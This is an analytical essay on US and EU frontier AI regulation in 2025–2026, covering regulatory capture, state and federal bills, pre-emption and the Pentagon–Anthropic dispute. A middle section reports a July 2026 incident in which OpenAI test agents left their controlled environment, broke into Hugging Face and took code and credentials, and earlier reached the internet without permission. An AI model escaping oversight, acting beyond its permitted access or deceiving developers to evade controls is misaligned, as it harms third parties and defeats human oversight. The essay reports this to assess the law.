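On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also blamed the company for a "regulatory frenzy" in the states that he said was hurting start-ups. Amodei replied a week later that Anthropic had supported SB 53's exemption for smaller companies and had proposed an early version of it. He said Anthropic had no reason to harm start-ups because they were among its most important customers.

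Sacks and Amodei argued again in August 2026. Replying to an investor's criticism, Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies down and give smaller competitors an advantage (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Sacks then wrote that a federal AI agency would be like a motor vehicle office, with long queues of models waiting for approval, and would handicap the United States against China. Jeremy Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, sided with Amodei, noting that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. His example shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but opening a restaurant costs far less than starting a frontier developer.

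Stigler's theory suggests that whether a rule keeps competitors out is a better test than its supporters' motives. SB 53 does little to keep competitors out, because its requirement falls on Anthropic and spares newcomers. Requiring a licence to train frontier models could exclude them, as could the coordinated slowdown that Amodei proposed in September 2026, if it restrained companies trying to catch up with Anthropic. Sacks's charge is therefore weak against the law that Anthropic supported in 2025 but stronger against some of its later ideas. Amodei may sincerely believe that a slowdown is necessary even though his company would profit from one.

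Sacks's side has interests too. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) noted that he and others on the White House AI team came from wealthy Silicon Valley circles. The largest technology companies have also put much of their effort into stopping rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. It asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it, Broadband Breakfast reported. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Those defeats are evidence against the idea that large firms get whatever rules they want.

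Research on AI lobbying is mixed. In a 2024 study by Kevin Wei and colleagues, 15 of the 17 AI policy experts interviewed described companies influencing which issues lawmakers consider. The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to weak regulation or none, which is the opposite of Sacks's complaint. Their answers are informed opinions and do not measure influence.

One theory of regulatory capture holds that companies overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can match. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for this in public comments, using AI models to extract the sources cited in 2,664 comments to ten federal agencies. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society organisations cited more research and law. They found little support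 for the view that comments alone let companies capture regulators.

The word "alone" matters because companies can also meet officials in private, pay for academic research or hire former regulators. The study counted citations and did not measure whether officials changed their minds. It cites work by Susan Webb Yackee and others, who found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules.

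Capture is at least as serious a problem for voluntary arrangements. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, writing in Townhall, praised the White House accord of September 2026 because industry helped shape it and it avoided years of agency rulemaking. But an agency has to publish its proposal and read objections, whereas the accord's signatories could settle its terms without doing either.

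### Lives and income lost to delay

Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, is the best-known defender of what he calls permissionless innovation. In his 2014 book of that name, he argued that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that a government guided by worst-case fears will prevent many of the best outcomes. The institute makes the same case for AI. It credits the American internet industry's success to the freedom to experiment and fail, and notes that some of today's leading AI companies were unknown to the public a few years ago.

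Medicine is the strongest example. Cancer kills about 600,000 Americans a year, and Thayer believes that AI could end this. If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 60,000 more deaths. Nobody can compensate people who have died, so the argument about irreversible harm that advocates of caution rely on also supports moving faster.

A rule causes deaths in this way only if it delays systems that would have saved lives. New medicines need clinical trials however quickly AI discovers them, so a 30-day review of a model would probably make little difference, but a several-year ban might make a large one. According to Kahn, Amodei conceded in August 2026 that AI companies had not yet "delivered on our big promises to benefit the world".

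Thayer cites an estimate that developers use less than 40% of their computing power to run models for users. He wants them to promise at least 75%. He thinks this would slow the race for better models but need not delay cures, and might even speed up medical research.

For income, the most striking figure is about $600 billion. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) claims that the federal government would save this much by 2035 if Congress displaced state AI laws. Trevor Wagener, CCIA's chief economist, added together two amounts:

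| | Cheaper contractors | Higher tax receipts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $1.3 trillion of federal spending on professional services over ten years | Forecast that AI will raise yearly output by 1.5% by 2035 |
| Assumed effect of pre-emption | 20% more use of AI, which makes its users 15% more productive | The whole of AI's gain |
| Result | 3% lower costs | $3.2 trillion of extra output over ten years, taxed at 17.3% |
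| Federal saving | $39 billion | $561 billion |

The multiplication is correct, but the larger amount rests on an implausible assumption. The 1.5% is the Penn Wharton Budget Model's projection of the effect of AI itself, as Knowledge at Wharton explains. Wagener credits all of it to pre-emption, which assumes that AI would add nothing to output for ten years if states had different laws. Yet he writes that adoption would "likely slow significantly" without pre-emption, which would still leave part of the gain.

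If pre-emption caused a fifth of the gain, the extra tax would be about $112 billion and the total saving about $151 billion. Even a fifth would be a guess, because Wagener did not measure how much state laws reduce the use of AI.

According to Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget*, the Congressional Budget Office's budget forecast already assumes that AI will raise productivity growth by 0.1 percentage points a year. Adding Wagener's figure to that forecast would therefore count part of the gain twice.

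The tax share is uncertain too, because it depends on how much of the new income goes to workers. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) reports that economists at Yale's Budget Lab found little change in federal revenue in 2030 if AI raises growth only slowly. Wagener's table shows a gain of $47 billion for that year. Six months before publishing it, he used a different forecast of AI's effect on growth in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) and put the total saving at up to $269 billion. His estimate of the total saving then more than doubled without any new evidence about what state laws cost.

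### Whether existing law is enough

Dickinson argues that courts can handle AI with principles they have used for centuries. For example, ChatGPT falsely stated that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. Defamation law applies to such a statement whether a person or a machine composed it. The developer can be liable if it designed the system carelessly, or if it learns of the falsehood and keeps publishing it. Similarly, the law against deceptive business practices covers a fake countdown timer on a shopping site, whatever software produced it.

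Accidents are harder. A self-driving car might swerve to avoid an obstacle that does not exist, and nobody may be able to trace the error to a particular decision. Dickinson admits that the usual ways of finding fault falter here, but he lists several legal options:

- leave the loss with the victim, who can buy insurance;
- make the company pay whether or not it was careless;
- presume carelessness when such an accident rarely happens without it, and let the company try to prove otherwise;
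- compare the system with the average harm that people and other AI systems cause when they do the same task.

Courts have some experience with the third option. In a case about Toyota cars that accelerated suddenly, a judge let the claims proceed even though the plaintiff's expert could not identify the exact software fault.

This is a strong answer to anyone who thinks existing law doesn't apply to AI. For many everyday harms, a special AI statute would add little except complexity. But a court that chooses among these options is in effect making a new rule, and it does so after the accident, when it is too late for the company to take more care. The options also differ greatly in who pays for the harm, so a developer cannot know in advance what the law requires of it.

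Dickinson's examples mostly involve a known victim and a company that can afford to pay. None of these doctrines solves the problem Shavell describes, in which a company can't pay for the harm it causes because the harm exceeds its assets. General law can even obstruct safety, since the Sherman Act makes it risky for competitors to agree to slow down.

People who think existing law is enough also have reason to be careful about pre-empting state laws. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, a paper against the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, warned that the ban's wording would block lawsuits by people whom AI systems had injured or defrauded. If this opponent's reading was right, the ban would have removed the protections that, in Dickinson's view, make new rules unnecessary.

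### What the opponents actually oppose

Opponents of AI regulation disagree about which rules to oppose. Dickinson objects to almost any law written for a particular technology. The R Street Institute rejects licensing and government ownership but accepts taxes and regulations that apply to everyone. Sacks specifically opposes creating an approval agency, but Axios reported that both he and Anthropic supported some kind of federal policy.

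CCIA objects to differences between state rules. At the panel Keith covered, its president, Matt Schruers, said the real question is whether the country has "a harmonized national approach". He was open to audits if lawmakers first decide what an audit should measure. The *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026), from a coalition organised by the free-market group Americans for Prosperity, similarly asked Congress to displace certain state laws temporarily while it wrote a lasting national framework. But three Republican members of the House opposed pre-emption as federal overreach, according to Reason (2025).

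Thierer has also written against state-by-state rules. The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off* replies that he and his co-author Frazier offer a false choice between one coherent federal law and a patchwork of state laws, because Congress had passed almost no lasting AI law. It adds that the cost of complying is trivial for companies worth trillions of dollars. This is a fair point about companies of that size, but it does not address Schruers's worry about small businesses that sell AI products in many states.

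The objections are stronger against some rules than others. A licensing authority has to judge a model before the public has used it, can delay its release, and decides who may enter the market, so the arguments about knowledge, delay and capture all apply. A duty to publish a safety plan requires much less knowledge from officials and keeps nobody out of the market, so its opponents have to rely mainly on its cost, which is small for a frontier developer.

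Thierer wants lawmakers to regulate what people do with AI, not how developers build it. This approach suits harms such as fraud or discriminatory lending, where the same model can be harmless or dangerous depending on who uses it. It is less suited to the July 2026 breach, because that happened during an internal test.

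## What binding rules require and where they fall short

Thierer would regulate what people do with AI, but most laws written for frontier models regulate their developers. Such a law can make a developer disclose information, submit to an audit, pay for harm, wait for a licence or shut a model down.

California first tried to combine several of these tools in SB 1047, which its legislature passed in 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to have a safety plan, a yearly outside audit and the ability to shut the model down completely. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public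 a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which is mostly a disclosure law. It kept the earlier bill's computing threshold but dropped the audits, the shutdown requirement and the ban on risky releases.

### Disclosure and incident reports

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Developers above the computing threshold must publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. About every three months, they must send the state's emergency services office a summary of the risks from using their models internally. New York's RAISE Act, which starts a year later, imposes similar duties but gives developers less time to report an incident.

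The EU's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

Two bills introduced in the US House of Representatives on July 23, 2026, would add federal duties. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925). Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917).

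| | Main threshold | Deadline for incident reports | Highest fine | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
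| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California's | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 operations, with more duties for bigger companies | 72 hours | $1 million a day, or $10 million a day for defying an emergency order | Bill only |
| AI Kill Switch Act | $100 million of computing and $500 million in revenue | 15 days | $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order | Bill only |

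The FRONTIER Act sorts developers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years:

- Every developer above the computing threshold would publish a report on each model it releases and report critical safety incidents.
- A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion, would also register, publish a safety plan and follow it, hire a yearly auditor, and send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from internal use every three months.
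- A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, would also need a licensed verifier to assess its safety at least every six months.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise these thresholds but not lower them. Raising them would protect small companies if computing becomes cheap. But the official could not extend the law to models that reach the same abilities with less computing.

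Internal use is the larger gap. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer has to publish its report on a model only when it makes the model available to others. Until then, it could use the model internally without telling the public anything about it. Officials would learn of the risks from a quarterly summary that the developer writes. A start-up that spent billions on training but had almost no revenue would not have to send this summary, because it would fall below the revenue threshold for a large developer, though it would still have to report critical safety incidents.

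Employees could fill some of this gap, because they often know about a danger before any official does. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public report a critical safety incident in confidence, so Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* slightly overstates the problem when it says the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. But the bill does not protect an employee from being fired for reporting such an incident. An earlier draft barred retaliation, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

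### Independent audits

An outside auditor can check what a developer says about itself. DLA Piper notes that, of the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, only Illinois's SB 315 requires an outside audit. The Illinois legislature passed it shortly before Obernolte and Trahan released their first draft in June 2026.

The FRONTIER Act provides for two kinds of check. A yearly audit determines whether a large developer has followed its own plan. A company can make this audit easier to pass by promising little, so the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for the plans. An assessment every six months determines whether a very large developer's precautions are good enough. It also covers models that the company uses only internally.

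The test for "good enough" is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In the earlier example, a model has a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion of damage, an expected loss of $200 billion. If the verifier expects $300 billion of benefits, the model passes even if the developer refuses to spend $30 billion on a precaution that would halve the risk and leave society $70 billion better off. A better test would be whether each further precaution is worth its cost. Both tests require a probability of disaster, which nobody can reliably calculate.

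Auditors may also hesitate to criticise a client. The developer would choose and pay the auditor, and an auditor that wrote a harsh report might lose next year's contract. The bill forbids either party to hold a financial interest in the other, and it forbids the developer to make payment depend on the result. Verifiers would face stricter rules. They would need a federal licence, have to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and send their reports to the government and the developer at the same time. They could lose the licence if a model they approved turned out to be unsafe.

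These safeguards are stronger than anything in the White House accord, but a verifier can only recommend changes. The developer must say within 14 days what it has done or plans to do in response, and the bill sets no fine for rejecting the advice. If the verifier sees an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary decides whether to act.

There may also be no verifiers qualified to do the work. The duty to hire one begins a year after the Under Secretary first licenses a verifier that can take on a client. If the Under Secretary never licensed any, through caution, neglect or hostility to the law, the duty would never begin.

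### Liability, fines and insurance

The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, even if they had approved the model that caused it. A victim could sue only over death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence that the verifier's wilful misconduct had caused it. Few firms would take the job without this protection, since a single mistake could ruin them. But it leaves the threat of losing a licence as the main incentive for verifiers to be careful.

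The FRONTIER Act leaves developers' own liability under general law in place. An early version of California's SB 813, a bill introduced in 2025, largely followed Ball's plan for private certifiers and would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over injury and property damage. This would have encouraged developers to seek certification, but it would also have given those with weak certificates less reason to take precautions that the certifier had overlooked.

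Fines can punish a violation before anyone is hurt, but many are small relative to a frontier developer's revenue. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $122 million a day in the first nine months of 2026, so a fine of $1 million a day would take less than 1% of it, and a fine of $20 million a day about 16%. Europe caps fines at 3% of yearly turnover, so the maximum grows with the company. The FRONTIER Act also provides for up to ten years in prison for anyone who wilfully violates an emergency order. The threat of prison can deter executives even when the damage would exceed their company's total assets.

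Neither federal bill makes developers buy insurance, so neither solves the judgment-proof problem. One approach would be to follow the Price-Anderson Act, the American nuclear law first passed in 1957. Under the Act, reactor owners buy private insurance and must all contribute to a common fund if one of them has a serious accident. A similar fund would give AI developers a reason to watch one another's safety. But there are far fewer frontier developers than nuclear reactors, and a fund large enough for a $20 trillion loss would bankrupt every member.

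### Licensing and a ban

The FRONTIER Act forbids a large developer to build or operate a frontier model without a current registration. The requirement resembles a licence, but to register, a company only has to identify itself and its owners, name contacts and pay a fee. The bill gives officials no power to reject a proper registration because they think the model is unsafe.

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, propose a licensing system for advanced AI. Their bill would stop development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence writes safety rules, and developers would then need federal approval before deploying an advanced system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent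 AI* (2026) reports that the department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycles and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities. People who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, and courts could dissolve companies that broke them.

The bill would also ban superintelligence permanently. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most people use the word for something far cleverer than any human. Today's frontier models already match people at many tasks, so the definition might cover products now on sale, depending on what "broad" means. The second part covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This is closer to what the sponsors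 fear, but a developer could hardly test for it safely.

Licensing is the only tool here that puts the burden on the developer to show that a model is safe, so it needs tests that can tell safe models from dangerous ones. If the tests are poor, the authority will approve some dangerous models and delay some harmless ones, and customers may trust a dangerous model because the authority approved it. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) explains that the White House opposes any new federal body with power to make rules for AI broadly, and prefers existing regulators and industry standards.

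### Orders to stop

A shutdown power lets a developer go ahead but allows officials to intervene when something goes wrong. The European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. That takes the model off the market, but the provider may still be able to use it in its own laboratory.

The AI Kill Switch Act would have the Department of Homeland Security require certain companies to keep the technical ability to stop a system from running, cut off its users or shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after finding that a serious incident had occurred and consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. The department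 would check that the company had obeyed, for example by inspecting its premises.

The Secretary can issue the order only after a system has done something that the bill counts as an incident, even if the system is about to cause a disaster. The bill does suggest that companies be ready to slow or restrict a system when there is a credible risk.

The FRONTIER Act allows earlier intervention. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction or a cyber weapon, autonomously carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime, or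 escaping human control.

The procedure has two stages. A provisional order can take effect at once and lasts up to 45 days. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must show adequate evidence for the order. The Secretary can then issue a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed only if the Secretary makes a new finding. A developer can challenge a final order in court, but before one is issued, it can bring only constitutional claims. A mistaken provisional order could therefore shut down a developer's main product for weeks before a judge considered the evidence. That would be a serious harm, though requiring a court hearing first might delay the order too long in a real emergency.

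The bill would also make this procedure the only way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI have criticised the use of older powers that Congress never designed for frontier AI and that give the affected company no due process. The FRONTIER Act would address much of this criticism, but officials might avoid the procedure by citing a different reason for a restriction, such as foreign espionage.

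Neither bill would help much once a model's weights are public or the model has copied itself elsewhere.

### Would these rules have applied to the Hugging Face breach?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's internal test ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released, as PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* reports. The table assumes each bill was already in force at the time.

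| Law or bill | Status in July 2026 | Would the breach have been covered? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, but without fines until August 2 | Unclear |
| California SB 53 | In force | Probably not as a reportable incident |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Probably, as a "loss of control" |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Probably not, because of its exclusion for testing |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Not yet introduced | Yes, if its pause covered the unreleased model |

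New York's law had not started, and the legislature in Illinois had passed SB 315 only weeks before.

SB 53 was the main American law in force, but it defines an incident narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The law also covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. A prosecutor would have had a better chance of showing that OpenAI had failed to follow its own published safety plan.

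The AI Act excludes much research and testing that takes place before a model goes on the market, so it is doubtful that the Act applies to the unreleased model. GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, was already available to some customers. The Act's definition of a serious incident, written for finished products, requires serious harm to health, property, the environment, critical infrastructure or fundamental rights, and it is debatable whether the theft of code and credentials qualifies. A voluntary code of practice that OpenAI has signed is clearer, with a first report due within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach.

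Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) presented the AI Kill Switch Act as a response to the breach. But the bill text on Lieu's website is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face announced the breach.

The first problem is that the bill is ambiguous about which companies and models it covers. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers only systems offered to third parties, which would leave out an unreleased model. But the bill's text applies this test to the company, which must operate a system that cost more than $100 million in computing, offer "such technology" to others, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means any system of that size, OpenAI qualifies through its older products, and the duties may extend to its unreleased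 models. If it means one particular system, every new model is exempt until at least the year after its release, because it earned nothing the year before its release. GPT-5.6 Sol would then have been exempt.

The exclusion for testing is a more serious obstacle. An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The bill requires red-teaming to be done in a controlled environment but does not define structured testing. OpenAI could argue that everything its agents did was part of a structured test. The government could reply that no test includes a break-in at another company, and that the agents had left the controlled environment. A court might accept either argument. Homeland Security could update the bill's definitions of covered companies and systems every year, but Congress would have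 to correct the definition of an incident.

Even a corrected bill would have changed little, because OpenAI could already stop its agents but had apparently not decided who should do it.

The FRONTIER Act comes closer. It counts any "loss of control" of a frontier model as an incident, does not exclude tests or require an injury, and requires developers to report whether the incident involved internal use. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan called the breach "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". But the bill does not define "loss of control". If the phrase covers only systems that people can no longer stop, the breach does not qualify, because OpenAI stopped the agents within days.

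The meaning of the phrase also determines when the 72 hours begin, because they run from when a developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. OpenAI connected its agents to the breach on July 20, so a report would have been due by July 23, two days after it told the public. But in late May its staff had seen agents reaching the internet without permission. If that was already a loss of control, OpenAI owed the government a report about six weeks before the attack. An official who received it could have asked why the tests were still running. The law would therefore have been most likely to prevent the breach under a broad definition, though such a definition would also produce many reports about trivial failures.

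The bill's yearly audit might also have helped. The auditor must examine whether the senior staff responsible for the safety plan have real authority, and a lack of such authority is close to what went wrong at OpenAI. An emergency order would have been less likely, because officials would have had to find a danger to more than 50 people or $1 billion of property.

Sanders and Casar's pause could have prevented the breach most directly, by stopping development of the unreleased model. Their requirement of approval before deployment would not have been enough on its own, because the agents escaped before any deployment.

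### Federal rules as a ceiling or a floor

If Congress passes one of these bills, it must decide how far to pre-empt, or displace, the states' own laws. A federal ceiling stops states from adding anything to the national rule, while a federal floor displaces only weaker state rules. Suppose Congress gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while one state allows 15 days and another allows 24 hours. A ceiling would replace both state deadlines with the federal one, but a floor would replace only the 15-day deadline.

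The first draft by Obernolte and Trahan, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of it, would limit state laws more narrowly but permanently. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reporting. They could still enforce general laws, regulate the use of AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases of AI.

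Supporters of a ceiling want one set of rules instead of a patchwork, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. The White House calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The argument has some merit. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so a strict California rule affects customers in Texas, who can't vote for California's lawmakers. Conflicting duties could also take up a safety team's time without making any model safer.

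Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called pre-emption a "generational mistake" and argued that states have protected people from technology companies while Congress stalled, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If states cannot go beyond federal law, protection depends on the quality of that law, and Congress may take years to correct a mistake in it. For example, if the FRONTIER Act's thresholds became too high, federal officials could not lower them and states could not fill the gap.

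The July text also leaves unclear whether an "obligation" is new because a state adopted it after the federal law or because it goes beyond the federal law. If new means going beyond the federal law, parts of SB 53 could lapse. The ban on state rules also appears to take effect immediately, while large developers would have a year to publish their safety plans and hire auditors. For up to a year, a developer might face no state or federal requirement to have a safety plan.

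On November 19 Trahan released an outline of a revised bill that would make the federal standard a minimum instead of a maximum. Broadband Breakfast reported that she had not published the full text ten days later. According to the November roundup by Lau and colleagues, the revision would also expand incident reporting, but Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Lieu would also reject a federal maximum, and is drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure.

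A federal floor, which lets states pass stronger laws, would not end the patchwork of state rules, and somebody would have to decide which state laws are stronger. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises this question about Trahan's outline. If a state demanded faster reports but covered fewer incidents, a court would struggle to rank its law against the federal one. A floor is probably still the better choice for frontier safety, because it would affect only a few very rich companies, which can follow the strictest deadline everywhere. The case for a ceiling, which stops states from going further than federal law, is stronger for everyday AI products, which many small firms sell across state lines.

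The Trump administration has tried to restrain the states without a new statute. An executive order of December 2025 required the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Pressure can work without that authority, as with Doug Fiefia's bill in Utah, which would have required safety plans and incident reports. The bill passed a House committee without opposition but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

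### What the November elections changed

On November 3, 2026, Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. From January 3, 2027, they will choose which bills get hearings and votes. They can also summon executives and demand documents, which may reveal more about the developers than some disclosure laws would. House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post. He wanted Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the old session ended, but in late November it was still in committee.

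The FRONTIER Act had not reached the House floor either. In September, Obernolte told Saxena that he hoped for a committee hearing in November and that a combined package could get a vote in December (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Any bill that has not passed by January 3 expires, and its sponsors must introduce it again.

Trump is still president and can veto whatever Congress passes. An override needs two thirds of the votes in each chamber, which is 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. The Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so at least four Republicans would have to vote with the Democrats before a bill reached the president.

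Some Republicans may be willing to support binding rules. Moran co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act and will help lead a new bipartisan caucus on AI safety. But in early December, AP found no clear consensus on what a final law should contain or whether it should override state laws. Democrats may agree among themselves sooner in the states. They will hold 30 governorships and gained full control of six more state governments, so states could pass new laws before Congress does.

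A federal law would also depend on officials who answer to Trump. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary who licenses verifiers and would personally decide on emergency orders. Under Lieu's bill, the Homeland Security Secretary would have the same discretion over shutdowns. Congress can demand reports and hold hearings when these officials do nothing, but neither bill requires them to stop a dangerous model.

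## Government pressure on AI companies without settled rules

The United States had no licensing law for frontier models in 2026, but in June a Commerce Department order put two of them out of use for 18 days. Earlier that year, the president and the Pentagon had tried to cut Anthropic off from every federal agency and military supplier. The officials relied mostly on export and government purchasing powers that Congress had not written with frontier AI in mind. A government can therefore have considerable control over AI without AI regulation, and companies may find that control harder to predict or contest than a statute.

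Discretionary control is government influence that officials exercise case by case, without published criteria or a fixed procedure. Most real powers lie somewhere between this and regulation by rules. Four tests help to place them:

- **Published criteria:** could the company have known in advance what would make officials act?
- **Stated reasons:** did officials explain their evidence, at least to the company?
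- **Appeal:** can somebody independent overturn the decision soon enough to matter?
- **Equal treatment:** would another company in the same position face the same decision?

The tests are partly about fairness, but they also affect safety, because officials who have to explain their decisions to a company that knows the technology are more likely to find out when they are wrong. But a decision that fails all four tests could still prevent a disaster.

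### The two uses that Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's main model, in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military always forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person deciding to. Judge Rita Lin described what happened next in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The two sides agreed on most of the facts.

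In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft contract terms for three months. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and bar it from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

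Amodei refused publicly on February 26. In a social media post the next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced in his own post that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon the same day.

Michael wrote a four-page risk assessment on March 2, one business day after Hegseth's announcement, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

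### Who should limit military uses

The government argues that elected leaders and the officials they appoint, not vendors, should decide how the military fights. The law already limits surveillance and the use of force. Voters can replace a president who sets bad policy but not Anthropic's executives. A supplier that forbids some lawful uses also creates uncertainty in the field. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either ban. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a more moderate case. He accepts that courts should review national security decisions and that a company may refuse government business, but he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the military's need for certainty.

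Anthropic argues that a supplier may refuse to sell its product for uses it considers unsafe. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and said the company had never objected to a particular operation. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. Anthropic also argued that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address, so a lawful use could still be an abuse. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic's bans on these uses had also been in force for about two years without causing alarm, and during that time the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

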